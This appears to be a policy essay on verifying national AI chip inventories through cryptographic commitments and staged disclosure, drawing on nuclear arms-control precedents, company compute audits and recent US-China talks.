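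The claim here is that the new record follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules. For instance, the time has to be later, the place has to be on an agreed list, and a journey has to take a plausible length of time. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, Russia sends a warhead by rail from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-na-Amure, which must take 72 to 80 hours. A blizzard delays the train by a day, so Russia can't prove it followed the rules. It marks the record as an exception and reveals its explanation, which the United States can accept or refer to a joint commission. At agreed intervals, each country can also pick some of the other's records and ask to see particular fields, such as the place and the operation.

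For State A, the rules might be that a chip may move only between declared sites, must arrive within two days, and can leave the register only with a destruction certificate or a receipt from abroad. A rival would then learn fairly quickly that something had changed and that the change was permitted. Unlike an updated site list, these records would not reveal that the energy laboratory had given 1,000 chips to the intelligence service. But as Perry and Zhukov acknowledge, a rival could match records to satellite observations, and a thousand new records on the day that trucks left the laboratory would be easy to interpret.

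The protocol checks the history of one warhead at a time and doesn't check totals. It also hides how many warheads there are until one side starts asking to see records. For chips, this would let State A publicly declare 200,000 H100-equivalents, include the ninth cluster in its secret commitment, and claim to have declared that cluster if anyone found it. To prevent this, State A would have to prove that its secret entries add up to the public total.

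Proofs like that are possible in principle. As Harack explained in Lawfare in 2026, one country can run agreed code on its private data and let another country verify the result without seeing the data. But summing 128,000 entries is a much bigger calculation than checking one record, and Perry and Zhukov don't attempt it in their prototype.

Perry and Zhukov have tested their protocol only in simulation. They ran 92 Russian and 59 American test cases with invented data, using rules they had developed with retired US officials who knew both countries' inventory systems. Their project team demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. On one rented server, each proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and generate, and the other side could check it in about 25 milliseconds.

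At that speed, a single server could process 38 records a day. State A's 18 daily failures would produce at least 36 records, one for removing each broken chip and one for installing its replacement. A country with 5 million chips would need about 36 servers, which it could easily spare. State A would want more than one server, because moving 1,000 chips at once would keep a single server busy for almost four weeks. A hash function designed for such proofs would speed them up considerably, but Perry and Zhukov used slower functions because the United States and Russia each trust their own national standard.

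### What inspectors still have to do

A commitment can't show whether the register was true to begin with. In Case 2, State A would commit to a register that placed the 2,560 missing chips at A1, and every proof would check out. If it moved the chips after committing, it could send no record of the move. An inspector would discover the gaps only by going to the racks.

Random sampling works with secret entries too. Inspectors pick positions in the tree, State A reveals those entries, and the inspectors look for the chips. Dummy entries make this slower. If only 128,000 of the 1,048,576 entries are real, inspectors have to pick about 1,230 to get 150 real chips. The share of real entries in the sample also lets inspectors estimate State A's total, which the dummies were supposed to hide, to within about 15 percent. State A would have to accept this disclosure or have a third party draw the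 sample.

Perry and Zhukov argue that governments have strong reasons to keep accurate warhead records, because a country that kept a false set might lose track of a real weapon, and foreign intelligence might notice the inconsistencies. This argument is much weaker for chips, because losing track of a few servers is only an accounting problem.

The team behind the warhead protocol came to see inspections as essential. In her foreword to Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024), *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, the former US arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller recalls that the tracking system covered only one element of verification. The team then spent the project's next phase adding on-site inspections and other measures.

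Most seriously, State A might never reveal the entries. The National Research Council compared a secret declaration to a sealed bid that can be opened only with the bidder's cooperation. If State A stopped after four sites, the rival would have those four entries and a code that it couldn't read. This was the scheme's attraction for North Korea, because the United States couldn't leave the talks with the rest of North Korea's secrets. A rival that had made concessions in return for the commitment would see it as a drawback.

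State A could also claim to have lost the random numbers in a fire, and nobody could prove otherwise. It could reduce this risk by splitting a key to the register among five neutral countries, any three of which could unlock it together, but it would then have to trust them not to do so early. More simply, an agreement could set a deadline for each entry and treat a missed deadline as a violation, whatever the excuse.

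## Moving in stages from a total to a full inventory

A commitment fixes what State A's register contains, but State A still has to decide what to reveal first. It could start with a national total and add detail later, with its largest sites, or with the chips it buys from now on. Whichever it chooses, the rival will worry that State A might stop after the easy disclosures.

### What to disclose first

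Going from coarse to fine, State A declares a total, then a site list, then a register. It reveals its least sensitive information first, and each later declaration has to add up to the one before. But the rival can hardly test the total. With an estimate accurate to within 20 percent, it could miss up to 50,000 hidden H100-equivalents, so it has little reason to offer much in return.

Declaring the largest clusters first gives the rival something to check at once. Suppose an agreement gave states 10 days to list every site of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days to list those above 10,000. State A would name A1 by day 10 and A2 and A3 by day 40. These three entries would cover 80 percent of its compute. But satellites would have found A1 anyway, and A2 and A3 are the military and intelligence sites, so State A would have to reveal its most sensitive locations in the second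 month. The cluster in Case 1 is too small to be listed at either stage.

A third order is to register new chips by serial number and leave the old stock as a total. State A then doesn't have to reconstruct years of purchase records, but the unregistered share shrinks slowly. If each year State A adds 60,000 H100-equivalents and replaces the 5 percent of its chips that fail, then after three years about 171,000 of its 380,000, or 45 percent, would still be outside the register. Countries whose stock grows as fast as the world average would get below 45 percent in a year.

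| Order | What the rival gets first | What it can't check until late |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse to fine | A figure of 200,000 | Where anything is |
| Largest clusters first | The location of half the stock | Small sites |
| New chips first | Serial numbers for 2027 purchases | The 128,000 older chips |
| Commitment first | A 64-character code | Everything, until State A opens an entry |

These orders combine well. On the first day, State A could commit to its whole register and publish the total. It could then record every new chip by serial number and open the old entries gradually, because the commitment would stop officials from rewriting them.

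### The stages in the MIRI draft

An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes six stages, beginning with talks between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues present them as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommended plan.

| Stage | What it adds on compute |
|---|---|
| 1. First transparency measures | "Limited declarations" of data from tracking chips, other hardware and research |
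| 2. More transparency | Yearly confidential disclosures about high-consequence AI systems, including their hardware and the locations and capacities of data centers |
| 3. Commitments and limits | Negotiations on the treaty's limits, and tests of ways to verify how chips are used |
| 4. The treaty takes effect | A register of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| 5 and 6. Preparing for superintelligence, then building it safely | No new declarations |

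The appendix gives no dates and no test that a country must pass before moving to the next stage. It also doesn't define "limited", though a national total would fit the term. In the second stage, the disclosures concern high-consequence AI systems, so State A could leave out a whole data center by claiming that it ran no such system there. Other countries would volunteer even less, giving only the number of data centers and large models they had above an agreed threshold.

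The biggest jump comes in the fourth stage. A country that had disclosed some locations would then have 120 days to list every chip in every covered cluster, including military ones. A better plan would use the third stage for practice, for example by having each side register one civilian site and let the other side sample it.

Governments can make some preparations without an agreement. The MIRI draft suggests that they start tracking chips now, share the locations of large data centers and avoid building covert ones. It also calls for intelligence agencies to estimate other countries' compute before the treaty takes effect, so that they can compare the first declarations with those estimates.

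### Going first alone

State A could also make its first declaration unilaterally. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would take nuclear weapons off its surface ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar pledges eight days later. Neither side agreed to verification. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, consider it certain that the United States kept this promise, because anyone can follow its military planning and purchasing. They think Russia probably kept its promises too, but they are much less confident. By the same reasoning, a unilateral compute total from an open government would be more credible than the same total from a closed one.

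A government might go first to challenge its rival to respond, or because it has little to lose. The United States, for example, would give up less than China by publishing a civilian total. Going first also lets a government propose the format. Patton and Podvig write that the reporting rules of New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, were a tested template that other nuclear powers could adopt, and that using definitions from a treaty adds accountability. State A would likewise be more believable if it used a published definition of an H100-equivalent instead of writing its own.

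Voluntary openness has limits because the state decides what to show and a rival may refuse to look. When Russia displayed a disputed missile in January 2019, American officials stayed away. Patton and Podvig therefore propose "demonstrative verification", in which a state makes a clear promise, publishes the procedure for checking it, and relies on monitoring tools that anyone can use, such as commercial satellites.

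The main example is a country with 300 missile silos that promises to load no more than 100. It publishes the coordinates of all 300 and a cryptographic commitment to a secret list of 200 empty ones. Every six months, a public random number from a source such as the University of Chile picks an entry from the secret list. The country opens that silo the next day, before it could have removed a missile, and satellites photograph it. After ten years, the country has revealed only 20 empty silos.

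Suppose the country actually had 150 missiles and listed 50 loaded silos as empty. Each draw would have a one in four chance of exposing the false listing, and four draws over two years would together have a 68 percent chance. The country could avoid exposure by unloading 50 missiles before every draw and reloading them afterwards, but Patton and Podvig doubt that anyone could hide so much work.

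State A could draw one of its sites at random every quarter and invite neutral engineers to check 70 randomly chosen servers there. In Case 2, where 320 servers' worth of chips are missing from A1, four visits would have about a 40 percent chance of exposing the gap if all eight sites were equally likely to be drawn. If each site's chance of being drawn were proportional to its declared capacity, A1 would come up half the time and the probability would rise to 93 percent. The method is still weaker for chips than for silos, because a satellite can photograph an empty silo but not an empty server. The rival would therefore have to trust visitors whom State A had chosen.

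The silo promise sets a ceiling without revealing how few missiles the country has. A similar ceiling on compute would suit a government embarrassed by its small stock. State A could promise to stay below 300,000 H100-equivalents through 2027 without admitting that it has 200,000. But this allows only a weaker check, since a rival with a 20 percent margin of error could prove a violation only if State A had more than 375,000.

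If no other state follows, State A has disclosed information and got nothing in return, and the harm depends on what it disclosed. A total is out of date within a year, and State A can stop updating it, but it can't take back the coordinates of site A2. A government acting alone should therefore disclose only a total, a ceiling or a commitment, and keep its site list for an exchange with other states.

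The rival could still check later declarations against the first figure, but a state can gradually stop keeping a promise that no one verifies. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, Russia and the United States both said they would stay within its limits, but the inspections and data exchanges that could have confirmed this had stopped.

### The case for small steps

Governments negotiating over weapons particularly fear a sudden shift in power against them, according to Harack and colleagues. Delivering a full register in one day could cause such a shift, because the rival would learn State A's targets, hardware and weaknesses before State A knew whether the rival would keep its side of the deal. Harack and colleagues suggest several ways to spread out the risk.

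One way to move in stages is to shorten the delay between committing to an entry and revealing it. A state might start with a delay of one year, then move to six months, three months and finally immediate disclosure. However, a commitment could conceal a lie for a long time if nobody opened any of it. The rival state therefore needs the right to have some entries opened early, chosen either at random or by the rival itself.

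A state could also exempt a few sites at first, up to an agreed limit that shrinks over time. If State A exempted A2 and A3, it would keep 30 percent of its compute out of view. The rival would still learn how much of its compute State A uses for work it won't show.

The rival's role in inspections can also grow gradually. Neutral inspectors might visit A3 for the first two years, and the rival's own inspectors could join later. Inspection reports could stay sealed for a while before the rival sees them, with a slightly shorter delay each year.

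Stages also let negotiators fix the rules. After the United States limited chip exports to China, NVIDIA designed new models for that market that complied with the limits. Under a compute agreement, anyone who wanted uncounted chips would have a reason to look for similar workarounds, and negotiators could revise the rules before the next stage began.

### Checking military chips later

Some military sites may stay closed for years whatever the timetable. To handle this problem for nuclear material, *Deferred Verification* (Podvig and Rodgers, 2017) proposes that states make a legally binding declaration of all their plutonium and highly enriched uranium, including what is inside weapons. Inspectors would check the weapons material only when it left the weapons programme for disposal, after the state had removed anything secret about its form. Podvig (2018), in a paper also called *Deferred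 Verification*, explains that the delay is necessary because nuclear-armed states will never give inspectors access to material in deployed warheads.

For State A, the closed part would be A2 and A3, with 36,000 chips. Inspectors would count chips at the gate instead of inspecting the halls, and would keep a running balance as in nuclear accounting.

At the failure rate assumed for the register, about 1,800 chips would be removed in the first year, and inspectors could read their serial numbers and then watch them being destroyed. When State A eventually retired the hardware or opened the halls, the remaining chips would have to match the balance.

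This suits chips better than warheads in one way, because most chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, while a warhead can stay in service for decades. State A therefore could not postpone the final count for long. But a late answer is also less useful. If inspectors discovered in 2032 that A3 had held 2,000 extra chips since 2027, they would have proved that State A lied, but only after it had used those chips for five years. Chips are also easy to smuggle past a gate, and the method does not cover the cluster in Case 1, since those chips are not behind a declared gate.

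### Iraq and South Africa

Critics can object that a staged process gives a cheating state time to hide chips. State A would know from the timetable which sites came next and could empty them first. A state that lies early will also find it hard to correct the lie, because every later document has to match it and officials who fear the consequences of admitting it will keep lying.

Disclosure in stages can go badly, as it did in Iraq. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, long-range missiles and nuclear-weapons material. Iraq left out most of its efforts to enrich uranium and denied having biological weapons. That summer it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden and kept poor records of the destruction. Inspectors then forced out one admission after another, although Iraq titled its successive accounts "full, final and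 complete" disclosures. It did not admit to having had an offensive biological programme until July 1995. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen weapons programmes, defected that August.

Iraq eventually told the truth about its stockpiles, but by then it could not prove it. The MIRI draft cites the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed Iraq's failure to cooperate with inspectors. In December 2002 Iraq denied having any banned weapons in a declaration of nearly 12,000 pages, and the United States invaded three months later. American investigators then found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

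However, Iraq is poor evidence against declaring in stages, because the Security Council had demanded everything within 15 days. It is better evidence that corrections hurt a state's credibility when they come after someone else has found the truth, as most of Iraq's did. The missing destruction records did at least as much damage, and a state that scraps chips without destruction certificates before its first declaration would create the same problem.

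South Africa handled its first inventory differently. It had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It gave the IAEA its inventory that October, including the uranium that had been in the weapons, but did not say what the uranium had been for. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons only in March 1993. By then inspectors had spent more than a year checking the inventory. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to calculate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have produced. The calculations left discrepancies at first, but the agency found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

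So South Africa disclosed its stock first and its history later, and the first figure held up. It also kept the records that inspectors needed and let them go where they asked. State A could copy this by declaring its chips in 2027 and explaining only later what the military ones had been used for.

The comparison is limited because State A would be keeping its chips and competing with the country that checked them. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it, while Iraq was disarming under threat. The two cases still offer a fairly narrow lesson, that a state should keep its purchase and disposal records from the beginning and report its own mistakes before anyone else finds them.

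### Company reports as a rehearsal

Companies own most of the world's AI chips, and they may have to account for them before governments do. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that frontier AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland describes the proposal as a first step. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, is a forecasting group that wants companies to slow the arrival of more capable AI.

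The auditors would check that the company uses the compute they can see as it claims, and that it has no other compute they can't see. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development depends on both checks. Suppose a company promises to wait a month before using a new model for its own research. Auditors would have to confirm that no internal cluster was running the model, and that the company was not doing the research through the service it sells to customers or with another firm's model. If the company had a hidden cluster, it could break the promise there.

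Lifland also argues that delaying training runs is not enough. Researchers would keep improving their software during the delay, and the unused improvements could cause a burst of progress when training resumed, or China could steal them. Capping the share of compute used for research would also slow software progress, but someone would have to verify that share. Lifland has only medium confidence in these arguments and applies them to companies, not governments.

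Still, the second job requires an inventory, and state declarations would need one too. If audits became routine, a government would have trained auditors, tested forms and a count of the commercial chips in its country. Adding a category for government customers would make the companies' reports directly useful for checking the government's own declaration. If a cloud company with 300,000 H100-equivalents reported that ministries had reserved 10 percent, the government's declaration should include those 30,000.

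However, company reports would leave out the hardest part of the inventory, the chips that an intelligence service owns and runs itself. A rival would also doubt auditors who depended on State A's government for their licences, and few governments would let commercial auditors into a classified hall. Company reporting would probably bring a civilian site list forward by a year or two but help much less with the military entries.

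### Official steps so far

The United States briefly made company reporting compulsory. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies and other organisations to tell the government about large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the same month as Biden's order, China set a national target of more than 3 × 10^20 operations per second by 2025, but a planning target for the whole economy is weak evidence of what the state holds.

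Talks between the US and China have not reached the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Washington wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). But the two sides kept chip export controls out of that month's talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Bessent later said in a speech that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

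The two countries have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which resembles part of the second stage in the MIRI draft, but have skipped the limited declarations in the first. Reuters reports that their leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A small addition to the existing dialogue, such as each side giving the other one civilian total, would be a more realistic request there than a site list.

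### A timetable for State A

State A's count has a reference date of 1 January 2027. If State A has 120 days to complete the register, it could proceed as follows, with its rival making the same disclosures on the same dates after the first stage.

| Date | What State A discloses | Test before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2027 | Public total by chip model, and a commitment to the whole register and site list | The rival publishes its own total, and each side explains any large gap between the other's estimate and its figure |
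| 1 November 2027 | Civilian sites (A1 and A4 to A8), to the rival only | The entries match the commitment and add up to 140,000, and visits to two randomly chosen sites find no large discrepancy |
| 1 May 2028 | Military and intelligence sites (A2 and A3), to the rival only | All entries add up to 200,000, and State A has answered ten questions about places the rival chose |
| 1 November 2028 | Civilian register, opened by random sample | No more than 15 mismatches in 1,000 checks, and makers' records agree with the register |
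| 1 May 2029 | Military register, opened by random sample under managed access | None, as this is the last stage |

From the first stage, State A would also record every new chip by serial number and renew its commitment every 90 days. If it kept adding 5,000 H100-equivalents a month, new chips would make up about 41 percent of its stock by May 2029. Inspectors would have watched those chips arrive, which would leave a smaller set of old chips open to dispute.

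The limit of 15 mismatches allows for the roughly 5 that clerical errors would cause. In Case 2, all the missing chips are from A1, where they make up 2.8 percent of the 92,000 on the civilian register, so inspectors would find about 33. The chance that an honest State A would fail is less than one in a thousand, and so is the chance that a cheating one would pass. The checks would take about 250 inspector-days if a pair of inspectors needs an hour for each server.

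In Case 2, State A could still keep the rival from ever learning of the violation by returning the chips to A1 before November 2028. But the rival would get most of what it wanted, because the hidden cluster would be gone. In Case 1, if State A leaves the ninth cluster out of its commitment on 1 May 2027, the rival's questions in 2028 or the makers' records later that year might expose the cluster, but neither is certain to.

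**Corrections.** With 128,000 entries, an error rate of half a percent means 640 wrong lines, so State A needs a safe way to fix them. These rules would separate most mistakes from cheating:

- State A may correct any entry without penalty until the next 90-day update, provided that the rival has not yet asked about that site or chip.
- It adds the correction to the record and leaves the old entry in place.
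- It attaches evidence, such as a delivery note for an extra chip or a destruction certificate for a missing one.
- If corrections at one site exceed 1 percent of its chips, inspectors recount the whole site.

If staff at A4 open a store room in June 2027 and find 60 unlisted chips, State A only has to report them, because they are less than 1 percent of the site's 9,000. If it "corrected" A1's count by removing 2,560 chips, or 4.4 percent, it would trigger a recount and have to show where the chips went. Corrections after the grace period should still be allowed, but each should trigger an inspection. A state that cheated could use the grace period to confess just before it was caught. That risk is worth accepting, because a rule that punishes every admission would encourage officials to do what Iraq's officials did.

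If State A misses a deadline, it should get a new date and 30 days to explain the delay, which might mean only that a ministry is slow. If it misses the new date too, the rival should suspend its own next disclosure, but both sides should keep updating what they have already declared. The rival should also gain the right to ask about ten more locations on the committed list without anyone's approval. The MIRI draft requires consensus in the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself.

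How well stronger penalties work depends on the country being punished. A supplier could stop selling chips to State A, but that threat would be less effective against China. Bessent told CNBC that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy while it builds its own industry, Reuters reported. The MIRI draft would require a country that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable all its covered clusters. No government would accept that as a condition of declaring a first total, though it might make sense once a treaty bans dangerous training.

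State A takes its largest risk on 1 May 2028, when it reveals A2 and A3. If the process stopped before then, the rival would have a total and six civilian sites, most of which it could have found itself. If it stopped afterwards, State A could not take back the locations of its military compute. The two governments should therefore hand over their military lists simultaneously, as India and Pakistan do with their nuclear sites. Neither should start that stage unless it could accept the process ending there, since India and Pakistan have not moved beyond it since 1992.
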